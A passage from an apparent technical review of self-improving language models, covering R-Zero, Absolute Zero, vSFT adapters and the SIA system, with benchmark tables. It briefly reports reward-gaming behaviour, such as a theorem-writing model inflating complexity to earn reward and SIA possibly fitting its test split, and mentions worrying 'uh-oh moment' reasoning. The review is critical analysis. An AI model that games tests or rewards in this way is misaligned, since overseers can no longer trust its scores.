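Huang and colleagues justify this formula with earlier theoretical work, in which a lower bound on how much a model can still learn from a problem is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This product is highest when the model succeeds half the time. But the theory is about accuracy, and R-Zero measures only how often the Solver's answers agree. A Solver can give the same wrong answer nine times out of ten. An ambiguous problem can also split the Solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward, although it has no correct answer to learn.

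### Scores after three rounds

Huang and colleagues ran three rounds on each of four models. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests and over three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. For the column "untrained Challenger", they trained the Solver on problems from a Challenger that had skipped step 2.

| Model | Math, before | Math, untrained Challenger | Math, R-Zero | General, before | General, R-Zero |
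|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 23.0 |

General reasoning improved even though the Solver practiced only on mathematics. Training the Challenger raised every model's mathematics score, but it accounted for only 1.6 of the 5.1 points that Qwen3-8B-Base gained. The other 3.5 points came from practicing on problems the untrained Challenger wrote.

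The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base may be much smaller than the table suggests. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model on the same seven tests and got 46.2 before training and 49.1 at R-Zero's best, a gain of 2.9 points instead of 7.4. Nearly all of the difference comes from the untrained model's score, perhaps because a base model's score depends heavily on how a test prompts it and extracts its answers.

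Training Qwen3-4B-Base on human-labeled problems brought its average score to 50.6, less than a point above its score with R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labeled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on the labeled problems alone.

### How wrong labels feed on themselves

A model can learn from its own votes because the most common of its ten answers is right more often than a single answer. Huang and colleagues checked answers to 200 problems per round against GPT-4o's. On the first round's problems, the untrained model was right 48% of the time, but the majority-vote labels were right 79% of the time. Training on these labels therefore improves the Solver at first.

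The labels become less accurate as the problems get harder. Their accuracy fell to 69% in the second round and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, accuracy over four rounds was 71%, 56%, 49% and 42%.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the Solver makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts and answers 14. The label is then 14. If the attempts split the same way during training, GRPO gives each answer of 14 an advantage of +0.82 and each answer of 12 an advantage of −1.22. Training makes the mistake more common, probably on similar problems too. In the next round, nine of ten answers to such a problem might be wrong in the same way. The program would then discard the problem as too easy, and the mistake would remain in the weights.

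Keeping the two roles in separate models slows this down. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both roles, 63% of its first-round labels were correct, compared with 71% for separate models, and its mathematics score fell in every round after the first. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

Wrong labels can't fully explain R-Zero's decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, but the model with 4 billion weights kept improving through the third round, when only 49% of its labels were right.

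### Absolute Zero: a program supplies the answers

Three months before R-Zero, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described a system whose labels don't depend on a vote. A single model writes and solves tasks about short Python programs. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

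The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The program must finish without errors, avoid software packages that could do damage, and give the same output when run twice. The process can start from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

In Absolute Zero, a proposed task gets no reward if the model always solves it or never does. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task that the model solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875. R-Zero's formula would give 0.25 for the same rate. Absolute Zero can favor hard tasks because it uses Python to confirm that a rare success is correct, whereas a rare answer in R-Zero may just be another mistake. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a formula like R-Zero's in Absolute Zero, and accuracy fell by 2%.

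Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized in code. It practiced only on code, but its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, and it occasionally wrote reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues, who called this an "uh-oh moment".

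In Huang and colleagues' comparison of short runs, Absolute Zero scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points lower than R-Zero on mathematics with all four base models, despite having reliable labels. This is partly because R-Zero trains on mathematics problems, while Absolute Zero trains on code.

### Checking the questions as well as the answers

An outside program can do two separate jobs, rejecting faulty questions and marking answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written itself. In some runs, Python first removed programs that failed or gave varying outputs, and in others it didn't. The Solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its own 16 answers agreed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid expression has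 exactly one value. The final accuracies were:

| Solver's reward | Python, faulty tasks removed | Python, nothing removed | Arithmetic, faulty tasks removed | Arithmetic, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python tasks and 53% on the arithmetic tasks.

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers, as long as Python had removed the faulty tasks. Without this filtering, even rewarding true outputs was useless, because the model filled its training data with programs whose output depended on chance, and the recorded output was often no better than any other. Programs in the arithmetic language can't depend on chance, and there the model rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting score. The model rewarded for agreement still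 got worse, because it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

Some leakage is tolerable. In runs that relied on agreement, accuracy on the Python tasks was still 65% when 20% of the faulty programs got through. When 40% got through, accuracy was only 0.4%, although the average over a broader set of tests hadn't yet fallen below its starting level.

R-Zero has no program that can reject a badly worded mathematics problem, and Li and colleagues found that step 3 makes this worse. Huang and colleagues had expected step 3 to help, because the Solver's answers to a faulty problem often disagree. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judge samples of R-Zero's problems. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and among the problems that step 3 kept in the fifth round, it was 27.6%. An ambiguous problem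 can appear to be of medium difficulty, just as a task with an unreliable verifier can.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid problems harm training. They trained one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model's average mathematics score was 46.5, and the second's was 49.9.

They also found that three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. The repetition penalty missed this because it compares wording, and it had split the most common type into 22 groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". It also notes that the penalty covers only the current batch, so the Challenger can return to old problems in later rounds.

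### What happens over more rounds

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero's performance declined after early gains, and that the decline came later in larger models. Li and colleagues extended the training to ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, below the 46.2 the model scored before this training. By then, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the valid problems.

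The decline doesn't always start so early. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero with the same model for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round but didn't start its lasting decline until the ninth. They explain this by a lack of new material. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how much harder it found the next round's text to predict:

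$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here D_t is the text from round t, and ℓ̄ is the small model's average prediction error per token. C_t reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked, so Wang and colleagues propose stopping when C_t stays low for two rounds in a row. This could keep a run from collapsing, but C_t measures novelty rather than quality, and a new kind of nonsense would also be hard to predict.

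Li and colleagues tried to keep the process going with a modified system, R-Quest. They first trained the Solver to reply "INVALID" to faulty problems. The Challenger then loses reward if most of the Solver's replies reject its problem, and gets none if a frozen copy of the base model judges the problem to be the same type as any of eight others. In each of ten rounds, R-Quest scored higher than R-Zero did at its best, and it reached its own best score, 51.9, in the tenth. It eventually collapsed without the validity check, while removing the repetition check made it decline slightly but stay above the base model. R-Quest isn't fully self-contained, because GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the examples that taught the Solver to recognize faulty problems, and some of these examples go back into the training data in every round.

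Reliable checking prevents this sort of collapse but doesn't guarantee continued progress. Even in Pu and colleagues' stable runs, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks eventually qualified for training, and learning stalled. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found another cause of stagnation in a system that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model that wrote practice theorems learned to make them artificially complicated. After nearly 200 rounds, over 80% of them had conclusions that joined several statements with "or". These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the Solver prove its target theorems.

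Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the Solver hasn't yet proved. With the Guide, the Solver was still proving new theorems after 200 rounds. But this system works toward a fixed list of 3,323 target theorems, whereas R-Zero has no targets apart from the prompt.

Collapse also occurs in models that don't write their own questions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes the same early gains and sudden failure in earlier experiments that used majority votes as a reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model trained on programming problems from existing human-made collections improved from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though this was a single run.

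### What people still supply

"Zero data" in both papers' titles means the researchers added no problems or answers to the training. Both systems generate their own questions, but R-Zero also generates its own labels, while Absolute Zero gets them from Python. The researchers chose the base models, which had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, and wrote the prompts, reward formulas and filtering rules. For Absolute Zero, they also chose the three types of task.

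People also supply the test sets, which R-Zero depends on because the Solver eventually gets worse and someone has to decide when to stop. Scores on these tests, which have known answers, identify the third round as the best, and the Solver's agreement with itself wouldn't have revealed the decline.

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists both systems under training the model's weights, while the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* counts newly generated tasks as a change in the environment, even when an agent writes them. By the definitions used here, both labels apply, as they do to SPADE. Training again improves the part of the improver that writes the tasks and leaves the rest fixed.

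### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it learned in pretraining. A common test compares the trained model with the base model on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes correct answers more frequent, the trained model should score higher when k is small, but the base model should catch up when k is large.

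Chae and colleagues found roughly this pattern for Absolute Zero. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions that the base model gives zero probability. This limit may matter little in practice, because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, and making a one-in-a-billion solution common would be a new ability for most purposes.

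*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion weights at first raised pass@1024, so the model was solving problems that it had previously failed in over a thousand attempts. Pass@1024 then leveled off while accuracy on single attempts kept climbing. The run did not test self-set problems, but it suggests that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve at one stage and make it more reliable at another.

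The best evidence that self-set problems can extend a model's abilities comes from Bailey and colleagues. Over 200 rounds of self-play, their model with seven billion weights proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights, but it had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem while the larger model had four. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, starting from the same small model. Self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level where the researchers estimate ordinary training would stop improving.

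R-Zero is less likely to extend a model's abilities in this way, because a correct answer that appears once in ten attempts usually loses the vote, and training then makes it rarer. A correct proof in Lean, by contrast, earns a reward even if the model finds it only once in many attempts.

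## vSFT: the same advice placed in the prompt or in the weights

R-Zero stores what it learns in the weights, and Reflexion stores it in the prompt. But they learn from different information, so their results can't show which is the better place for an improvement. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, made a more direct comparison. Their agent fails a task and gets written advice, which goes either into its prompt or into a LoRA adapter. A hypernetwork writes the adapter straight from the advice, so the weights change without a training run. (The name is short for "verbally supervised fine-tuning".)

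### From text to an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork can generate a LoRA adapter much more easily than a full set of weights, because an adapter contains far fewer numbers. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork that reads a short description of a task and outputs an adapter in one run through the network. According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, a model with these adapters averaged 74.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.8% for adapters trained separately on each task. On new tasks, the average was 66.3% when the hypernetwork's training rewarded good answers and 61.8% when it learned to copy existing adapters.

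Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, extended the method to whole documents. The frozen model reads the document, and the hypernetwork uses the model's internal activity at each layer to write that layer's part of the adapter. Training compares two versions of the model. One has the document c in its prompt, and the other has only the adapter H_φ(c). For a question x, training brings the second version's probabilities for each answer y closer to those of the first:

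$$\min_\phi\ \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training changes only the hypernetwork's weights φ. The trained hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new document in less than a second. On SQuAD, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a hypernetwork in which information also passes from deeper layers back to earlier ones, and pretrained it on six billion tokens of text. A newer design, from *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does better than earlier generators but still worse than a model that reads the document in its prompt. This gap is expected for Doc-to-LoRA and the newer design, because both train the adapter only to imitate a model that has the document in its prompt. vSFT has a different training target,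 so the weights can do better than the prompt.

### How vSFT turns a diagnosis into new weights

Suppose the invoice agent fails because the form rejects 03/04/2026, and a supervisor writes, "In this form, write dates as year-month-day." Reflexion would add this sentence to the agent's prompt. In vSFT, the hypernetwork turns it into an adapter, and the agent never sees the sentence. Each attempt has four steps:

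1. The hypernetwork reads the agent's general instructions, a few worked examples and the feedback so far, and writes an adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter. Its prompt contains only the task and what has happened in the current attempt.
3. If the agent fails, the supervisor reads the record and writes new feedback, which consists of a reusable skill and a diagnosis of this failure. The supervisor is a language model and can be the same model as the agent.
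4. The program adds the feedback to a short memory, dropping the oldest entry if the memory is full.

The agent's weights in attempt t are

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta \oplus h_\phi\big(p, F, M^{(t)}\big)$$

Here θ is the model's original weights, h_φ is the hypernetwork, p is the instructions, F is the examples and M^(t) is the feedback in memory. The symbol ⊕ means adding the adapter, which changes each affected matrix W to W + αBA, where α sets the adapter's strength. SEAL also turns text into an adapter, but by gradient descent on training examples the model wrote. vSFT needs no gradient descent once the hypernetwork is trained.

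To train the hypernetwork, Wen and colleagues first ran a Reflexion agent on practice tasks, with the instructions, examples and feedback in its prompt. They kept only the final, successful attempt at each task it solved. Then they took the instructions, examples and feedback out of the prompt, gave them to the hypernetwork, and trained it to write adapters that made the agent repeat the successful actions:

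$$L(\phi) = -\,\text{mean}\Big[\log \pi_{\theta \oplus h_\phi(c)}(a_s \mid q_s)\Big]$$

In this formula, c is the text given to the hypernetwork, q_s is the task and everything that happened up to step s, and a_s is the action the successful agent took next. The expression π(a_s | q_s) is the probability that the agent with the adapter takes the same action.

The training data contains only successes, so the adapter isn't trained to reproduce cases in which the agent read good advice and ignored it. STaR filters its training data similarly.

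Wen and colleagues started from Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork, whose adapters led to success rates near zero without the additional training. An adapter that helps a model answer questions about a text evidently doesn't make the model act on that text.

### The same reflections in two places

Reflexion and vSFT don't fail the same tasks on the first attempt, so their final scores partly depend on different starting points. Wen and colleagues therefore selected the tasks that both failed on the first attempt. They kept the wording of the reflections the same and changed only whether the agent received them in its prompt or through its weights.

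The agent often didn't follow the reflections in its prompt, whether or not they would have helped. Wen and colleagues conclude that advice steers the agent more reliably when it is trained into the weights. In later attempts at the tasks both methods had failed, vSFT solved substantially more than Reflexion did. These results agree with the earlier finding that agents often ignore the lessons in their own memories.

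The text was the same in both cases, but the hypernetwork had learned from thousands of attempts in the same kind of environment, and the agent that read the reflections had not. An adapter could therefore contain general knowledge about the tasks as well as the advice. One of Wen and colleagues' baselines, an agent fine-tuned in the ordinary way and then run with Reflexion, helps to separate the two. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, this baseline solved 90.0% of the tasks in the split that resembles the training tasks, compared with 92.9% for vSFT. In the split with unfamiliar settings, it solved 76.1%, compared with 92.5% for vSFT. So training on the environment could account for most of vSFT's lead over Reflexion in the familiar split, but almost none of it in the unfamiliar one.

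In another test, on a different domain, a hypernetwork trained on ALFWorld generated adapters from instructions to produce data in a specified format (JSON). The model followed the format more often with these adapters than with the same kind of instructions in its prompt, especially when the format was complicated. Knowledge of households can't explain that result, although ALFWorld's instructions also include strict rules about output.

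*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and written skills instead of reflections. With the skill in its prompt, the agent solved 52.9% of ALFWorld's familiar tasks and 56.0% of the unfamiliar ones. With an adapter that a hypernetwork generated from the same skill, it solved 74.3% and 69.4%. Here too, the hypernetwork had learned from expert attempts. But when the researchers trained all of the agent's weights on the same attempts and left the skill in the prompt, it solved only 53.6% and 51.5%. The hypernetwork also had the advantage of pretraining on about 171,000 skill documents.

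The adapter had a smaller lead when the agent answered questions by searching for information. It averaged 35.6% over seven datasets, against 32.6% for the prompt, but the prompt led on two of them, by 7.8 and 12.8 points. The weights seem to be a better place for advice about how to act than for the contents of a document, at least with current hypernetworks.

### Scores on household tasks and shopping

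The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, which also served as its own supervisor in the results below. WebShop is the simulated shopping site on which Reflexion originally failed to improve. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, average | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, one attempt | 63.6% | 50.7% | 57.2% | 18.8% |
| Reflexion | 82.1% | 75.4% | 78.8% | 30.8% |
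| GRPO | 81.4% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| GiGPO | 80.0% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| vSFT, first attempt | 61.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 24.5% |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 49.0% |

Averaged over both ALFWorld splits, vSFT beat Reflexion by 13.9 points and GRPO by 8.7. On the familiar split alone, it beat Reflexion by 10.8 points and GRPO by 11.5. On WebShop, it beat Reflexion by 18.2 points and GRPO by 4.8, but GiGPO did slightly better than vSFT. Wen and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning methods with their own setup and warn that the results may differ substantially from those in the original GiGPO paper.

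vSFT needed far less practice. Collecting its training data took 10,712 rollouts on ALFWorld and 86,533 on WebShop. GRPO's standard settings require 284,160 and 926,720, so vSFT used 3.8% and 9.3% as many. On ALFWorld, total training time on a single GPU fell from 623 hours to 54. These figures leave out the earlier training of Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork, which anyone can reuse, and the extra attempts that vSFT makes at test time.

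Those attempts took about as long as Reflexion's. On the familiar ALFWorld tasks, vSFT took 608 seconds and Reflexion 592. Writing and loading the adapters took 65 seconds, but shorter prompts and fewer steps offset most of that time.

### How fair the comparisons are

GRPO's score in the table comes from one attempt at each task, whereas vSFT could try up to ten times and stop when it succeeded. On the first attempt, vSFT solved 64.7% of the ALFWorld tasks and GRPO solved 84.0%. GRPO is therefore the better choice for an agent that gets only one chance, or that can't tell whether it has failed. LaMer, which also trains an agent to use several attempts, showed a similar trade-off on two of its three benchmarks.

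Wen and colleagues also gave the reinforcement learning agents nine attempts, three at each of the temperatures 0, 0.1 and 0.2 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). GRPO's ALFWorld average rose from 84.0% to 85.8% and GiGPO's from 75.8% to 86.1%, both below vSFT's 92.7%. These temperatures are low, and at 0 a model nearly always makes the same choices, so three attempts add very little. More varied attempts might have narrowed the gap further.

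Wen and colleagues also applied vSFT to the agent that GiGPO had trained, without retraining the hypernetwork. When GiGPO alone had one attempt, it averaged 75.8%, compared with 78.1% when Reflexion was added and 84.3% when vSFT was added. When GiGPO alone had nine attempts, they cut the rounds of feedback from ten to two to make the budgets more similar. GiGPO alone then scored 86.1%, compared with 86.5% with Reflexion and 88.7% with vSFT. Adding vSFT solved only seven more tasks than GiGPO alone.

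The supervisor also has information that a reinforcement learning agent doesn't get. When it diagnoses a failure, it can read the complete record of another task that an agent solved. This extra information could account for part of the lead over GRPO, which learns only from scores. It can't explain the result of the controlled comparison, because both versions of the agent received the same reflections.

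A stronger supervisor improved the results considerably. When Qwen-Plus wrote the feedback, both for the hypernetwork's training data and at test time, vSFT reached 96.7% on ALFWorld and 59.8% on WebShop. Reflexion with the same supervisor reached 83.5% and 44.8%, so the advantage of placing the advice in the weights was about as large as before. When Qwen-Plus also made the attempts in the training data, vSFT reached 99.7% and 62.0%. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model, scored 99.7% and 59.8% with Reflexion.

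Most of the gain on WebShop seems to come from the training data rather than from better advice at test time. When Wen and colleagues kept the original hypernetwork and used Qwen-Plus only at test time, the success rate was 50.4%, compared with 49.0% when the agent supervised itself. With GLM-5.1, the best of the eleven supervisors they tried this way, it was 56.0%, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it was 54.0%. Training with Qwen-Plus is better described as transferring a stronger model's skill to a smaller one than as self-improvement. The 92.7% and 49.0% in the table are for an agent that learned from its own attempts and feedback.

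### Whether the improvement lasts

In vSFT, a change to the weights is less permanent than a note because it is held in a temporary adapter. The base weights θ never change, each new adapter replaces the last one, and the next task starts without any of the feedback from the current one. Only the trained hypernetwork lasts, and it is a learned ability to adapt, like the starting weights in MAML. By the definition used here, an adapter that is discarded after one task is an adaptation within a task, even though it consists of weights.

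The feedback is ordinary text, so a program could save it and regenerate the adapter when needed. Someone could also delete a bad line and generate a new adapter without it. This avoids one drawback of changing weights, but it doesn't show how a given sentence affects the model once the hypernetwork has converted it.

To get a lasting improvement, Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from all the tasks the agent had solved in one split into a single adapter, which the agent kept for every task. They merged them with a version of TIES. For each weight, TIES ignores very small changes, determines whether most of the remaining change is upward or downward, and combines only the changes in that direction. They tested the merged adapter on the split it came from and on the benchmark's other split.

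In both cases, the agent with the merged adapter did substantially better than vSFT on its first attempt. That first attempt already includes the instructions and examples, so the gain must come from the feedback. The test is mild, because ALFWorld's two splits contain the same six kinds of task. Wen and colleagues tried to do the same with text by having Qwen-Plus summarize all the feedback into one list, which stayed in the agent's prompt. The list gave much smaller gains and hardly beat a single attempt without it. This doesn't prove that weights work better, since a single summary is a crude form of memory. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only the relevant lessons, and ACE, which keeps them as separate items, both improved results on later tasks.

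An adapter that is always active can also affect unrelated work. Wen and colleagues generated one from the ALFWorld instructions and examples, then ran the model on 13 tests of how it handles long texts. The average score fell from 44.3 to 38.6. The score for looking up a value in a long list fell from 54.6 to 12.4, but the score on multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3. An agent can avoid most of this problem by using each adapter for only one task.

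### Combining generated adapters

Other experiments suggest that generated adapters are difficult to merge when each one holds different facts. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated an adapter for each of several documents, merged the adapters, and asked the model questions about all the documents. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Their own method instead merges the hypernetwork's internal descriptions of the documents, then produces one adapter from the result.

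| Hypernetwork and merging method | One document, no merging | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, TIES | 66.8 | 43.7 | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | 66.8 | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, TIES | 56.8 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| SHINE, Latent Merger | 56.8 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Merging inside the hypernetwork helped, but with ten documents most of the information was still lost. Wen and colleagues' merged adapter worked, even though they used the combination in the first row, Doc-to-LoRA's design with a version of TIES. This is probably because averaging preserves what the adapters have in common, and feedback from many household tasks repeats the same few lessons, such as checking that an object is there. Ten documents hold ten separate sets of facts, so averaging weakens each set. Yang and colleagues also found that generated adapters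 resemble one another much more than separately trained ones do, though they tested only question answering.

Simply adding adapters together carries a different risk, because the total change can become too large. When Yang and colleagues combined ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters without scaling them down, the score fell to 0.6. In the *LatentSkill* experiments, even a single adapter could be too strong. The agent solved 74.3% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks at an adapter strength of 0.6 but only 22.9% at 1.2, compared with 43.6% without an adapter.

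Two skills that share some advice cause the same problem, because adding their adapters counts the shared advice twice. *LatentSkill* tests this on 31 tasks in which the agent examines an object under a lamp. The agent solved 21 with the adapter for that skill alone and 20 after the researchers added the adapter for picking up objects. It solved 25 when they split both skills into parts, generated an adapter for each part, and included the shared parts only once. vSFT's supervisor already separates reusable skills from diagnoses of particular failures, so a system could merge only the skills. However, the adapters that Wen and colleagues merged contained both.

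## SIA: one system that changes both its program and its weights

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites an agent's scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and also trains a LoRA adapter for the agent's model. They argue that the scaffold shapes how the agent searches and acts, while training gives the model an intuition for the subject "that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

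### One model improves another

The agent that does the tasks runs on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights that anyone can download and train. A different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the improving. It first writes a simple scaffold from a description of the task. After that it acts as the "Feedback-Agent", and each round has three steps:

1. The task agent works through the task, and the program records every prompt, response, tool call and answer.
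2. The Feedback-Agent reads this record along with the scaffold's code and the scores.
3. It either writes a new scaffold and leaves the weights alone, or starts a training run that changes the adapter and leaves the scaffold alone.

The Feedback-Agent also chooses the training algorithm. It used GRPO on one task and PPO on another. On a third, where most attempts failed completely, it chose a method that weights each attempt i by its reward r_i:

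$$w_i \propto e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Suppose three attempts earn 0 and one earns 1. With β = 0.5, the successful attempt gets 71% of the weight, and with β = 0.25 it gets 95%. The code adjusts β during training so that no single attempt gets too much of the weight.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves gpt-oss-120b but stays the same itself, and gpt-oss-120b never takes over the job of improver. SIA is therefore not recursive, and "self-improving" fits it only loosely, since one company's model improves another's. Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the improver across many tasks to choose between scaffold and weight changes, which would improve it too.

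### Results on three tasks

In the legal task, the agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and must pick the right charge from 191 options. In the second task, it writes a program for a graphics chip (GPU) that carries out one step of protein structure prediction, and the score is 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. In the third task, the agent works with measurements of gene activity in single cells, which record many active genes as zero. It must fill in the missing values with an existing method called MAGIC, and a perfect score is 1.

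| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | Scaffold and weight changes | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU program | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| RNA denoising | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Scaffold changes account for about two thirds of the gain on the legal task and four fifths on RNA denoising, though the initial scaffolds for both were very weak. On the GPU task, scaffold changes only reduced the running time from about 14,300 microseconds to 12,483, and weight training then reduced it to 1,017.

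Most of the scaffold changes were ordinary software engineering. For the legal task, the Feedback-Agent built a conventional text classifier that uses 5,332 solved cases to learn which short character sequences go with each charge. For the GPU task, it added code that passed compiler errors back to the model in a structured form. For RNA denoising, it added tools to run MAGIC with many different settings and compare the scores.

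After weight training, the model wrote GPU programs that used the chip's fast shared memory and chose suitable block sizes, which it had not done before. On RNA denoising, it added two lines of code that turn negative values into zeros and round the rest to whole numbers, since molecule counts can't be negative or fractional. No earlier scaffold had included this step.

### Whether the two changes do different work

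Those two lines are a problem for the claim that weights can hold improvements a scaffold can't. Anyone could paste them into the scaffold, or write "round to whole numbers" in the prompt, and use the original weights. The improvement came from training, but it didn't have to be stored in the weights. Much the same may be true of the GPU programs. In the GEPA experiments, a prompt with information from technical manuals made GPT-4o much better at programming an unfamiliar chip. SIA's scaffold search didn't produce such a prompt, but one may exist.

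It is also unclear what the model learned on the legal task. Hebbar and colleagues describe each training attempt as a script that the model writes to classify the cases, so training should make it better at writing classifiers. Elsewhere they say that training made the model better at distinguishing similar charges, such as different kinds of theft. A better script could distinguish them more accurately even if the model knew no more law than before.

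The experiment's design adds to the uncertainty. The Feedback-Agent can in principle alternate between changing the scaffold and training the weights, but on all three tasks it trained the weights only after scaffold changes had stopped helping. Hebbar and colleagues report no version that changes only the weights, so the gain from training might not have needed the improved scaffold. They also don't match the computing budgets of the two phases. The table gives the best result from each phase, and a phase with more attempts is more likely to produce an unusually good one. Sampling the same number of programs from the untrained model would have shown how much of the GPU result came from training.

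The legal result has a more serious weakness, because the system may have trained on the test cases. The benchmark has separate training cases, but Hebbar and colleagues describe the scripts in weight training as "executed against the test split", and the rewards may have come from those runs. With 913 test cases, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so picking the best of 100 equally good scripts would add about four points at most. Such luck can't explain a 20-point gain, but training repeats the selection many times and could fit the test cases much more closely. The 70.1% is therefore poor evidence of how well the agent would classify new cases. This matters less for the GPU task, where a fast program is useful however the agent found it.

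### Two optimizers and one test

Hebbar and colleagues raise a related concern based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The usual analysis assumes a single optimizer, but SIA has two, both optimizing for the same fixed test. The scaffold search favors scaffolds that help the current model score well, whether or not they help it do the task. Training then updates the weights using attempts made through that scaffold, which may later change. The scaffold and weights can settle into a state where changing either one alone can't raise the score, but the agent would do badly with a slightly different scaffold or model.

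Suppose the invoice form accepts any date in the right format. The scaffold search adds code that treats the first number as the month, turning 03/04/2026 into 2026-03-04. Training then rewards the model for leaving date formatting to this code. On a British invoice, where 03/04 means 3 April, the agent enters the wrong date and still passes the test. If a later scaffold drops the code, the form will again reject the model's dates.

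Hebbar and colleagues didn't test the trained weights with other scaffolds, so this warning is only an argument. Experiments on prompts, the simplest part of the scaffold, provide some of the missing comparisons.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

SIA's creators know of no other system that changes both its program and its weights, but Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had described one three months earlier in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. (This is Lunjun Zhang, not one of the Zhangs behind ACE and the Darwin Gödel Machine.) In their method, E-SPL, the model attempts the same problems under several prompts. E-SPL trains the weights using each attempt's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. It also uses these averages to find the best prompt, which a frozen copy of the model then revises based on the same attempts.

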